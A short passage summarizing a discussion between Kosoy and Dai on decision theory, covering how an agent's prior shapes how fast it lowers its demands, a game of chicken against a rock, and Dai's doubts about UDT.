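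How fast an agent lowers its demands depends partly on its prior, and Kosoy doesn't think there is a single correct one. An agent does well in the kinds of universe that its prior favours, so no prior is best in all of them. She also argued that no ideal theory could always produce a unique outcome. In a game of chicken against a rock, which never swerves, any sensible theory recommends swerving. Two agents following the same ideal theory would have to share the advantage equally, perhaps by tossing a coin, so the rock would do better against such an agent than another such agent would. Dai replied that he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior were arbitrary, and that he still thought UDT might have been a wrong turn.
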